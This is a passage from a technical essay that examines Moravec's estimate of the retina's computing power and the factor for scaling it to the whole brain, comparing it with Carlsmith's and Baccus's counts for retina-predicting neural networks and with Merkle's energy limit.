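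Even so, the objection has a limited effect, as Sandberg conceded. He knew of no better measure than MIPS, and he expected its uncertainty to matter less in estimates that were accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Moravec knew from experience that a program may use only a small part of a machine's nominal power. During a sabbatical in 1992 he tried to run one of his mapping programs on a CM-2 Connection Machine, an array of 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program repeatedly had to line up two grids of data, and the processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work. The workstation on his desk delivered 20 MIPS. He tried half a dozen arrangements before concluding that two workstations would have been better and cheaper. This difficulty is less serious for the retina, because an edge detector needs only a small neighbourhood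 of pixels, and Moravec found the CM-2 very good at problems that fit neatly on a grid.

### Instructions and floating-point operations

Moravec's 10^9 instructions a second amount to fewer than 10^9 FLOP/s, because only the arithmetic instructions count as FLOP. Of the 76 instructions in the direct 5 × 5 filter, 49 are arithmetic (25 multiplications and 24 additions), and the other 27 load, compare or store numbers. Strictly, if the program keeps brightness as whole numbers, it performs no floating-point operations, but most people who make such estimates would count the arithmetic anyway.

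An instruction can also do more than one arithmetic operation. Moravec's correlator is an early example. For each pixel, it adds the brightness to one running sum, the square of the brightness to another, and the squared difference between the two patches to a third. Written out in full, that is six arithmetic operations and a load. Moravec did it in three instructions by storing each number and its square together in a table, so the program could look up squares instead of calculating them and update two sums with a single addition.

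Many modern processors have vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once, and some of these multiply and add in one step. A processor that handles 16 numbers at a time can run the 5 × 5 filter on 16 neighbouring points with 25 loads, 25 multiply-and-add instructions, one comparison and one store. That is 52 instructions for 16 detections, or just over three per detection, although each detection still takes 49 arithmetic operations.

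Arithmetic operations are a more stable unit than instructions for comparing machines of different periods. On the older, simpler machines Moravec had in mind, an instruction did at most about one arithmetic operation, unless the programmer found a trick like the table of squares. His 10^9 instructions a second therefore correspond to between half a billion and a billion arithmetic operations a second. That difference barely affects an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a reader who compares his figure with the instruction rate of a modern vector processor could be wrong by a factor of 20 or more.

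### Later judgements and a modern comparison

Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University in Ireland, told Carlsmith that Moravec's estimates of the computation needed for robot vision were likely accurate, given Moravec's expertise in the field (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, 2019). Pearlmutter was relying on Moravec's competence rather than a separate measurement, but his opinion still has some weight because Moravec wrote such programs professionally. Carlsmith cited it as a reason to hesitate over the far greater computation required by models that predict the retina's nerve signals.

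Carlsmith also gives a figure for a more recent vision program, EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, or 10^9 operations per image. He gives 224 × 224 pixels as a typical image size for such networks, which works out to about 20,000 operations per pixel, 200 times the number Moravec allowed per detection. If the computation grew in proportion to the number of pixels, processing million-pixel images at ten a second would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

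But the network does a much harder job. Classifiers of this kind choose among 1,000 categories of object, and Carlsmith notes that units which detect edges appear in their early layers, before most of the processing. The 20,000 operations therefore cover much more than edge detection. Carlsmith finds it plausible that such networks do some non-trivial fraction of the retina's work, such as edge detection, along with much that the retina does not do. He gives this as one reason to suspect that models predicting the retina's nerve signals use more computation than the retina's job requires. Pearlmutter was wary of comparing such networks with the brain at all. According to Open Philanthropy, he was concerned that they seem to need more layers than the brain may have available, which might mean that programmers are still missing something about how to recognise images.

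Edge detection alone now takes very little of a computer's capacity. The 5 × 5 filter would need just over three vector instructions a point, or about 33 million instructions a second to cover a million points ten times a second. A processor core that executes three billion instructions a second could do this in about 1% of its time. The filter would perform 490 million arithmetic operations a second, about half of Moravec's billion.

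## Models that predict the retina's nerve signals

Neuroscientists have built neural networks that predict how strongly each ganglion cell will fire from moment to moment in response to a film, a more demanding job than finding edges. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s at the scale of a human retina, or 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Multiplying these estimates by 100,000, Moravec's factor for scaling from the retina to the brain, would put the brain at 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP/s.

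### A salamander network and a primate network

The first network comes from the laboratory of Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford. Carlsmith used the 2019 preprint by Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, *The dynamic neural code of the retina for natural scenes*. The final version appeared in 2023 as *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*.

The group recorded from the retinas of tiger salamanders with an array of 60 electrodes. They showed the retinas greyscale photographs on a grid of 50 × 50 squares, each 0.05 mm wide. The picture drifted at random, as it does on the retina when an animal holds its gaze still, and once a second it jumped to a new place or a new photograph. The group fitted the network to about an hour of these recordings, then tested it on a different minute of film, which they had shown five to ten times.

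The network is convolutional, so it applies the same filters at every position in the image. For each 10-millisecond step, it processes the last 40 images, or 400 milliseconds of film. The first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 × 15 squares and all 40 images, and applies them at 36 × 36 positions. The second layer has eight more filters, each covering 11 × 11 positions of the first layer's output, and applies them at 26 × 26 positions. Both layers set negative results to zero. The third layer computes a separate weighted sum of all the second layer's outputs for each ganglion cell. The network produces a firing rate for each step rather than exact pulses, though Baccus thought it would be easy to generate pulses from the rates.

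The network's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at a little over 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The retina's responses also varied between showings, and a cell's average response in one set of showings correlated with its average in another at about 0.8. The network therefore came close to the highest score possible with these data.

The second network is recurrent, which means it keeps a summary of past images in its own units and has to read only the newest image at each step. Batty and colleagues describe it in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (2017). They fitted it to recordings of how ON and OFF parasol cells in isolated macaque retinas responded to a projected film of natural scenes. The network has two layers of 50 units and reads a patch of 31 × 31 pixels every 0.83 milliseconds. According to Carlsmith, it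 captured about 80% of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's changing response that repeats when the film is repeated.

Neither network replaces a human retina. Both work only on small black-and-white images. The published salamander results come from 26 cells, 25 of them OFF types, because most of the ON cells responded too erratically to be useful. Parasol cells are a minority in the primate retina. The salamander network cannot reproduce slow adaptation because its memory covers only 400 milliseconds. Baccus's group had not really tested it in dim light or in rapid changes between bright and dim. The group also had not checked whether it reproduces the correlations between neighbouring cells, which most researchers think carry information.

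### Baccus's count

Baccus and his colleagues counted the network's arithmetic operations, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) sets out the calculation. They counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and setting a negative result to zero as one more.

| Layer | Calculation | FLOP per 10-millisecond step |
|---|---|---|
| First | (40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 | 1.87 × 10^8 |
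| Second | (8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1) × 26 × 26 × 8 | 1.05 × 10^7 |
| Third, for one ganglion cell | 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 | 10,816 |

Predicting the signals of a single ganglion cell takes a total of 1.97 × 10^8 FLOP per step, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. That is 20 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina.

The first two layers need the same number of operations however many ganglion cells use them, and each additional cell adds 10,816 operations per step, so multiplying that figure by a million would overstate the retina's total. Baccus could easily imagine the network serving 676 cells, one for each position in the second layer, or 2,500, one for each square of the image. With 2,500 cells, the total rises only to 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell. Carlsmith rounded this to 10^7 and multiplied by a million ganglion cells to get 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina.

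Carlsmith wrote that he was unsure how to choose the number of cells. The choice matters, since 15 cells sharing the network would need over a billion FLOP/s each. But 2,500 is a sensible number for a comparison with Moravec, because it gives each ganglion cell one point of the image, and Moravec also matched a million fibres with a million pixels. The total can also be worked out for a single large network with a million image points and a million ganglion cells. This network loses almost no positions at the edges, so it applies the first two layers' filters at about a million positions. The first layer then needs 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s and the other two add about 2.6 × 10^12, for a total of 1.7 × 10^13, which is the same order of magnitude as the total based on 2,500 cells.

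For the recurrent network, Carlsmith made the estimate himself. Each of the 50 units in the first layer takes in 961 pixels and the 50 first-layer outputs from the previous step, so the layer does 50,550 multiplications per step. (His note gives 48,050 because it leaves out the 50 earlier outputs, but the rounded result is the same.) The second layer adds 5,000. Counting additions too, a step takes about 111,000 FLOP. At about 1,200 steps a second, the network needs 1.3 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how many cells could share a network and assumed one cell per network. A million cells then need about 10^14 FLOP/s.

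The recurrent network needs ten times as much computation per second as the convolutional one because it uses a shorter time step. If it ran every 10 milliseconds, it would need 1.1 × 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, almost the same as the salamander network when that network's computation is shared among 2,500 cells.

### Where the factor of 9,000 comes from

Moravec allowed each ganglion cell 100 operations ten times a second, or 1,000 a second. The salamander network uses about 9,000 times as many. Neither Baccus nor Carlsmith breaks this ratio down, but Baccus gives enough numbers to do so.

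At one position, the first layer performs 15 × 15 × 2 operations for each of 40 images and each of eight filters. That is 144,000 FLOP per step, 1,440 times Moravec's figure of 100. Running 100 steps a second instead of ten multiplies the difference by another 10. The network partly offsets this increase by having only 1,296 first-layer positions for 2,500 ganglion cells, about half a position each. The two later layers add a fifth to the total.

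| Difference from Moravec's assumptions | Factor |
|---|---|
| Filter 15 squares wide (450 operations, not 100) | 4.5 |
| 40 images read at every step | 40 |
| Eight filters at each position | 8 |
| 100 steps a second, not 10 | 10 |
| 1,296 positions shared among 2,500 cells | 0.52 |
| Second and third layers | 1.2 |
| **All together** | **about 9,000** |

Some of the factors are better supported than others. The retina's ten-millisecond response time supports the faster rate. The use of eight filters also has some support, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried different numbers and chose eight as the fewest that gave close to the best predictions.

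The factor of 40 is the largest and the least justified. A ganglion cell responds to the recent past as well as the present, but the network reprocesses all 40 images at every step, although 39 of them were also in the previous step's input. The screen also changed only 30 times a second, so the 40 images include at most 14 different ones.

### The same filters with less arithmetic

The first layer can be computed with fewer operations without changing the predictions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted the 15 × 15 filters as a stack of seven small filters, each 3 × 3, and afterwards multiplied the stack out into one large filter. The stack has 6,336 adjustable weights, while the large filters have 72,000. Both forms give the same output because only multiplication and addition happen between the small filters. Baccus counted the operations in the large form. Counted the same way, the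 stack needs about 2.5 × 10^7 FLOP per step instead of 1.87 × 10^8, a more than sevenfold reduction.

A bigger reduction in computation is possible if the filters are separable in space and time, meaning each is a single spatial pattern whose strength rises and falls over the 40 images. The program then applies the pattern only to the newest image, which takes 225 multiplications, and stores the result. It then multiplies each of the last 40 stored results by a weight and adds them up, which takes 40 more multiplications. The whole filter takes 265 multiplications instead of 9,000, about 34 times fewer, and the number of additions falls by about the same factor.

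This changes the model, because the surround of a real receptive field often responds slightly later than the centre, and a single separable filter cannot reproduce that delay. The sum of two separable filters can, and it still saves a factor of 17. Someone would have to refit the network to find out how much accuracy it loses, but modellers already use separable filters. *The openretina Project* (D'Agostino, Zenkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package for retina models that includes them among its standard parts.

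With separable filters, the first layer falls to 5.5 × 10^6 FLOP per step, but the total for the whole 2,500-cell network falls only about fivefold, which comes to 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a retina. The third layer now accounts for most of the computation, because every ganglion cell there draws on the full 26 × 26 grid, a region 1.3 millimetres across. Few cells can need input from that whole region. When the same group fitted simpler models to single cells, discarding everything outside a window half a millimetre wide improved the results. If each ganglion cell drew on a window of that size, 10 × 10 positions, the retina's total would fall to about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

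So the design can do about 90% less arithmetic with the same three layers, eight filters and 100 steps a second. It would still need 800 times as much arithmetic as Moravec allowed.

### Retina models in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks predict the salamander recordings somewhat better. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on the same 26 cells. A 2016 network from Baccus's laboratory reached a correlation of 0.61 and the later one 0.72, against a ceiling of 0.80. The paper's own version reached 0.75. It differs from the 0.72 network in its first layer, which multiplies pixels by one another as well as by fixed weights, so that a filter can respond to particular combinations of light across space and time. Even a filter covering only 3 × 3 pixels and three images has 27 inputs, which form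 378 different pairs, counting each input with itself. The last few hundredths of correlation may therefore take a lot of extra arithmetic.

In *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) tried to make the salamander network smaller by replacing its end with units whose activity builds up and decays at learned rates. These models have 47,000 to 60,000 adjustable weights, compared with 227,000 to 422,000 in their copy of the convolutional network. The smaller models came closer to the actual firing rates but predicted the timing of the peaks less well, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.57, against 0.57 to 0.59 for the convolutional network. The scores for both kinds of network are lower than those of Azeglio and colleagues, and the two studies used different selections of cells. Dobek and colleagues also found the original network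 hard to reproduce and had to change how they trained it.

A model with fewer weights does not necessarily need fewer operations, because a convolutional filter reuses each weight at every position, while the last layer uses each of its weights once. In the copy made by Dobek and colleagues, each additional ganglion cell adds about 10,800 weights to the last layer. With 27 cells, that layer has nearly 300,000 of the model's 422,000 weights, but it needs very little arithmetic when there are few cells. Most of the weights removed in the smaller models come from this layer. These models still begin by passing the same 40 images through convolutional layers, which perform most of the operations.

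The accuracy is less impressive across several species. D'Agostino and colleagues tested standard convolutional networks on recordings from mice, salamanders and marmosets, using the same measures for all three. On films, the networks explained between 45% and 71% of the explainable variance. Networks that read a single image and have no time dimension did much better on still photographs. Stills are an easier test, so the scores are not comparable, but much of the difficulty and most of the arithmetic in a retina model evidently come from handling changes over time. Increasing the image resolution from 18 × 16 pixels to 72 × 64, which is 16 times as many pixels, also consistently raised the share of variance explained in the mouse data.

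A peer reviewer of *The openretina Project* described current models as "far from performance ceilings", but warned that noise and errors in the recordings may account for some of the shortfall. The 2025 review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* calls deep neural networks the most successful models so far. It describes a common design for still images, with two rounds of filtering, each followed by a nonlinear step, but suggests that two such layers may be too few for natural films.

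### Are the networks too big?

A network may need far more arithmetic than the process it models. In his Open Philanthropy interview, Chichilnisky compared this to approximating a cosine with a polynomial, which can be as accurate as needed given enough terms but is much more complicated than using the cosine itself. Baccus expected that his own networks could become simpler if they included some of the nonlinear mechanisms that biologists have found in retinal cells.

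His group's later work supports this for one effect, the response to an omitted flash. The full network reproduced this response without being trained on flashes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues traced which of the network's internal units caused it, and used this to build a reduced model with three pathways and two layers that reproduced the response's main features. But no one would expect a model with three pathways to predict the response to a film.

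Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, makes a broader case for simplicity. In his model, a ganglion cell's response is

G = Σ *w* · N(*B*),

where *B* is the light signal after one bipolar cell has filtered it over space and time, N is a simple nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero, and *w* is the strength of that bipolar cell's connection. Some effects need a second sum of the same form for the amacrine cells. With different filters and strengths, Meister argues, this model accounts for direction selectivity, motion anticipation, sensitivity to approaching objects and most of the other known effects. The step N is essential. Without it the whole sum collapses into a single linear filter, and the cell can do little more than blur, sharpen or compare.

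Meister does not say how much computation his model needs, but we can estimate it roughly. Baccus puts the retina's cells other than receptors at roughly 10 million and thinks a model might need about one unit for each. If each unit has a separable filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels and 40 images, it needs 65 multiplications and about as many additions, or 130 FLOP, per step. At 100 steps a second, 10 million units need 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. If each of a million ganglion cells then sums 100 inputs, that adds 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The total is 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 150 times Moravec's figure and a sixtieth of the figure for the salamander network.

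In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar reached a lower estimate by counting connections. Carlsmith reports that Sarpeshkar assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, which gives at least 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found little justification for the assumption, and the rate of 12 a second is open to the same objection as Moravec's rate of ten. At 100 steps a second, with an addition for every multiplication, the same billion synapses need 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, close to the count for Meister's model. The agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence, because both counts assume the same rate and about one multiplication per connection.

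### Or does edge and motion detection leave out most of the work?

The salamander experiments also tested something close to Moravec's detector. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their network with linear-nonlinear models, which give each ganglion cell one filter over space and time, followed by a threshold. Such a filter can subtract a surround from a centre and an old image from a new one, as Moravec had in mind. A model with a window of 10 × 10 squares and a separable filter takes about 280 operations per step, the same order of magnitude as Moravec's figure of a hundred. On natural scenes, the linear-nonlinear models predicted the cells' responses substantially worse than the network did.

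At least in salamanders, then, one comparison per fibre does not describe the signal the fibre carries. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute this failure to the strongly nonlinear way the salamander retina adds up light across space. The human retina may be closer to Moravec's picture, because each midget cell in the fovea takes in light from a very small area. But even at 10^13 FLOP/s, the networks leave a good part of the response to a film unexplained. This also counts against Moravec's estimate, since some of the rest may take more computation to explain, although better data or a better design could also explain it.

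How much of this a machine needs depends on its purpose. Baccus thought most researchers would accept a model as complete if it matched each cell's responses as closely as the cell itself repeats them, and also matched the correlations between cells. Such a model would be enough almost by definition, but a machine could see without meeting that standard. Chichilnisky said that individual human retinas may use different neural codes. If they do, and people with different codes see equally well, good vision doesn't require any particular pattern of pulses.

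A high correlation doesn't guarantee good vision either. Baccus's example was a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The tiger might make up a very small fraction of the signal, so missing it would hardly change the correlation.

Some recent work starts from an idea of what the retina is for. For *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (2026), the Zenke Lab trained a model on natural films to predict what would come about 100 milliseconds later, under limits that represent the energy a real retina can use. Without being fitted to recorded cells, the model developed receptive fields like those of the retina and reproduced several of the retina's known effects. If the retina's job is prediction, edge and motion detection are part of how it does that job, and a program that just detected edges and motion would do only part of it.

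The difference matters most for people who build artificial retinas. A prosthesis has to send signals that the brain can already interpret, so its designers need to reproduce the retina's code. Chichilnisky noted that large neural networks are a practical problem for them because the hardware uses so much power. On the counts above, such a device would need roughly 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s to replace a whole retina. Moravec was building robots, which can use any signals that let them find their way. For them, 10^9 is still a fair figure for detecting edges and motion at ten images a second, or about 10^10 if the robot has to react as fast as an eye.

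## The factor of 100,000 from retina to brain

Estimates of the retina's computing power range from Moravec's 10^9 instructions a second to the 10^14 FLOP/s of the primate network. Scaling any of them up to the brain requires choosing a factor. Moravec used 10,000 in 1988 and 100,000 in 1998, and other ways of comparing the two tissues give factors from 1,000 to a million.

### From neuron count to volume

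Moravec recalled in 2004 that for *Mind Children* he had scaled up by the number of neurons. For his next book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That raised his estimate for the brain from 10^13 to 10^14.

Moravec's 1998 paper *Brains, Eyes and Computers* gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000 rather than 10,000, which would put the brain's computing power at only 10^12. He may have used a higher count for the brain in 1988. A standard textbook of the time gave a range of 10^10 to 10^12 neurons, and the top of that range is 10,000 times the retina's 10^8. Or he may have started from 1,000 and raised it to allow for the size of the cells. Carlsmith quotes a remark in *Mind Children* that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average. In powers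 of ten, 10,000 is halfway between the ratio by neuron count, 1,000, and the ratio by volume, 100,000.

The second explanation seems more likely, because the size of neurons doesn't affect a plain count. If it is right, Moravec moved in 1998 from a compromise between count and volume to volume alone, a smaller change than he later remembered. Carlsmith cites the 1988 book for the statement that the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina, but the sentence comes from the 1998 article.

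Moravec explained why he preferred volume in the peer commentary on that article. He argued that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, using the same energy and materials. Natural selection should therefore favour whichever arrangement gets the most useful computing out of a given amount of tissue. Computing per cubic centimetre should then be similar across the nervous system, while computing per neuron varies with cell size. He thought mass would work just as well, since tissue is mostly water.

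Moravec's estimate of 10^9 instructions a second for the retina comes to 10 for each of its 10^8 neurons, while scaling by volume gives 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that an average brain neuron does the work of 100 retinal ones. Moravec found ratios of this size plausible, suggesting that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Those 50 neurons have a total of only 2,500 synapses, so he evidently did not expect computing to rise in proportion to the number of synapses.

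His argument requires that retinal tissue and brain tissue use about the same power per gram, and the available figures are consistent with this. Carlsmith quotes a calculation by Sarpeshkar in which 0.2 grams of rods use 2.1 milliwatts in the dark, or about 10 milliwatts per gram. A 1,500-gram brain that runs on 20 to 25 watts uses 13 to 17 milliwatts per gram.

Tissues that use the same amount of energy do not necessarily do the same amount of computing, though. About 40% of the brain's volume is white matter, which consists of long insulated fibres that carry signals between regions. The retina's equivalent is the optic nerve, which Moravec did not count as part of the retina. Excluding white matter from the brain's volume as well would reduce the factor by about 40%.

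### The size of the retina

Moravec never published dimensions that give a factor of 100,000. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* he describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume is then at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times that. For a factor of 100,000, a retina of the same thickness would have to measure five and a half millimetres on each side.

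*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes a wider and thinner retina, with its edge- and motion-detecting circuitry in a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. The factor is 48,000 if the patch is round, with a volume of 0.031 cubic centimetres, and 37,500 if it is square. Moravec then scaled by weight. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, a 1,500-gram brain comes to 75 million MIPS, which he called "almost 100 million".

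At 50,000 MIPS per gram, a retina worth 1,000 MIPS weighs 0.02 grams. Moravec states this weight in *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an article for *Scientific American*, where he says the brain is 75,000 times heavier and again rounds up to 100 million MIPS. But by the dimensions in the same article, two centimetres across with circuitry a tenth of a millimetre thick, the retina would weigh about 0.03 grams, so the factor should have been nearer 50,000.

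Moravec counted only a tenth of a millimetre because, as he explains in the 2008 article, the retina consists mostly of light-sensing cells. This is fair, since the vision program in his comparison starts from a camera image and the camera has already done the light sensing. Counting the full half millimetre would reduce the factor to about 10,000.

The width is harder to defend. Carlsmith reports much larger dimensions from Sarpeshkar, who gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. A retina of that size has a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres and weighs 0.4 grams, 20 times as much as the one Moravec described in 2008. The factor from retina to brain would then be about 4,000.

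The geometry of the eye suggests that both areas are wrong. An adult eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its surface is about 1,800 square millimetres, too small to hold a retina of 2,500. Allowing a millimetre for the wall of the eye leaves an inner surface of about 1,500 square millimetres. The retina lines roughly two-thirds of that, or 1,000 square millimetres. Moravec's two-centimetre disc covers 314, less than a third as much. The comparison should use the whole retina, because the million fibres of the optic nerve come from all of it.

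| Retina | Area (mm²) | Thickness (mm) | Volume (cm³) | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1998 dimensions | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30,000 |
| His 2000 patch, circuitry only | 314 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 48,000 |
| The same patch, full thickness | 314 | 0.5 | 0.157 | 9,500 |
| Sarpeshkar's dimensions | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 3,750 |
| Whole retina, circuitry only | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15,000 |
| Whole retina, Sarpeshkar's thickness | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 9,400 |
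| Whole retina, half a millimetre thick | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3,000 |

The factor of 15,000 is the most consistent with Moravec's method, because it counts only the layer whose work he was estimating, across the whole retina. This more careful measurement of volume gives the brain 1.5 × 10^13 instructions a second, roughly the figure he published in 1988.

### Sandberg's case for counting neurons

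In a March 1998 comment, Anders Sandberg considered the factor of 100,000 a trivial error, since Moravec gave the correct number of neurons later in the same article. He wrote that the volumes of the retina and brain cannot be compared because the two tissues differ in structure and constraints. By his count, the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, a ratio of only 1,000 to 10,000.

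Sandberg concluded that Moravec's 10^8 MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. His numbers support the size of this correction but not its direction. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 gives 10^6 MIPS, and multiplying it by 10,000 gives 10^7. If neuron count is the right measure, Moravec's figure is therefore 10 to 100 times too large. In his reply, Moravec defended volume as the measure but didn't point out the error.

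In the same comment, Sandberg made a separate estimate from the signals that pass between groups of cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It came to 10^10 MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure. That may be why an upward correction seemed natural to him, but this estimate does not use the retina. Carlsmith considers Sandberg's upper count of 10^12 neurons too large. Without that count, the factor is 1,000 and the brain needs only 10^12 instructions a second.

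Scaling by neuron count also has a weakness, because it attributes more than half of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that makes up about a tenth of the brain. Sandberg put 30 billion of the brain's 100 billion neurons in the cortex, and most of the others are very small cells in the cerebellum. Moravec's argument about the size of neurons is a good answer to this problem.

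Moravec did not always follow his own rule. In *Ripples and Puddles*, his justification is that all the brain's neurons seem to work about as hard as the visual system's, which is a claim about work per neuron. If every neuron in the brain worked as hard as the average retinal neuron in his estimate, the total would be 10^12, a hundredth of the figure he gave.

Much of the disagreement between the two measures comes from the receptors. Moravec left them out of the retina's volume in his later articles, but his count of 10^8 neurons includes them, and they make up most of it. Baccus estimates that the retina has roughly 10 million other cells, which gives a factor of 10,000 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith puts the number in the tens of millions, and 30 million would give a factor of about 3,000. Baccus also suggested to Carlsmith that in bright light it might make more sense to count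 only the cones among the receptors, roughly 5 million cells. Adding those to the 10 million other cells gives a factor of about 7,000.

Without the receptors, neuron count gives a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 and volume gives 15,000. The choice between them hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude estimate. A factor of about 10,000 has better support than either the 1,000 from the full neuron count or Moravec's 100,000.

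### Merkle's calculation of 1989

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist best known as one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, made a similar calculation a year after *Mind Children* appeared. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed that a centre-surround comparison takes about 100 analog additions, which add continuous quantities instead of digits. He also assumed that each ganglion cell's comparison is repeated 100 times a second. For a million optic nerve fibres, this gives

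10^6 × 100 × 100 = 10^10 additions a second for the retina.

Merkle took these assumptions from a private communication from Tom Binford, who worked on computer vision at Stanford. This gives Moravec's allowance of 100 operations per detection some support from a second specialist. The support is not fully independent, because Moravec did his own early vision work at Stanford and Merkle thanks both men for their help.

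Merkle scaled up from the retina to the brain by comparing neuron counts. He used 10^8 neurons for the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain, which gave a factor of 100 to 10,000 and a brain estimate of 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. He described this as in good agreement with Moravec, whose estimate of 10^13 is in the middle of the range. The estimates agree because two differences cancel out. Merkle's estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's, but his factor, assuming 10^11 neurons in the brain, is a tenth of Moravec's 10,000.

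Merkle's rate is better supported than Moravec's, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and a program needs at least 100 samples a second to follow it. Multiplying Merkle's 10^10 operations a second for the retina by 10,000 gives 10^14 for the brain, the same as Moravec's 1998 figure. The results match because Moravec's rate is about ten times too low and his scaling factor is about ten times too high.

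Merkle also worked out a limit from the brain's energy supply. In an insulated nerve fibre, an impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation that are about a millimetre apart. At each jump the cell membrane discharges and recharges like a small capacitor. The energy stored in a capacitor is

½ × *C* × *V*²,

where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. For one gap and the stretch of fibre next to it, Merkle used 9 × 10^−13 farads and 0.11 volts, which gives about 5 × 10^−15 joules per jump. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful signalling. Ten watts pay for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.

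He then needed to know how many synapses a signal crosses per millimetre. People recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. At a delay of one millisecond per synapse, the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That is one synapse per millimetre, which also gives a limit of about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second.

This limit is about two orders of magnitude above the estimate from the retina. Merkle did not find the gap surprising, because an analog addition is a higher-level operation than a signal crossing a synapse. A single centre-surround comparison depends on signals crossing many synapses. He concluded that the brain's raw computing power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second. The energy limit allows every retina-based estimate in his range, so it does not help in choosing a scaling factor.

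### Carlsmith's range of factors

Carlsmith gathered five ways of comparing the retina with the brain and applied each to three estimates for the retina: Moravec's and those based on the two neural networks.

| Basis | Scaling factor | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
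| Volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| **Overall** | **10^3 to 10^6** | **10^12 to 10^15** | **10^16 to 10^19** | **10^17 to 10^20** |

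With Moravec's retina figure held fixed, the choice of scaling factor from retina to brain can change the estimate for the brain a thousandfold. His estimate of a hundred instructions per detection is uncertain by a factor of only about five either way.

The five rows contain less independent evidence than they seem to. For both mass and volume, the high end is Moravec's rounded 100,000 and the low end comes from Sarpeshkar's 0.4-gram retina. The energy row also depends on that weight, because Sarpeshkar estimated the retina's power use by multiplying its weight by the power used per gram. A 0.16-gram retina would use proportionally less energy, which would raise the energy factor from 4,000 to about 10,000.

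Scaling by synapse count is the only method that can put the brain above Moravec's estimate of 10^14. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, though Carlsmith could not tell where the number came from, and the brain has 10^14 to 10^15. These counts imply an average of 10 synapses per neuron in the retina and 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain. If computing depends on connections, the brain does far more of it per cubic centimetre than the retina, so scaling by volume understates the difference between them.

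Moravec's estimate of 10^9 instructions a second for the retina's 10^9 synapses works out to one instruction a second per synapse. Applied to the whole brain, this closely resembles the least demanding version of the mechanistic method, which counts one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse and assumes about one spike a second. But Moravec's edge detector replaces many synapses with one short sum, and the number of synapses poorly predicts the length of that sum. Synapse count is a better basis for scaling up a model that performs a calculation for each connection, such as the one in Sarpeshkar's estimate for the retina.

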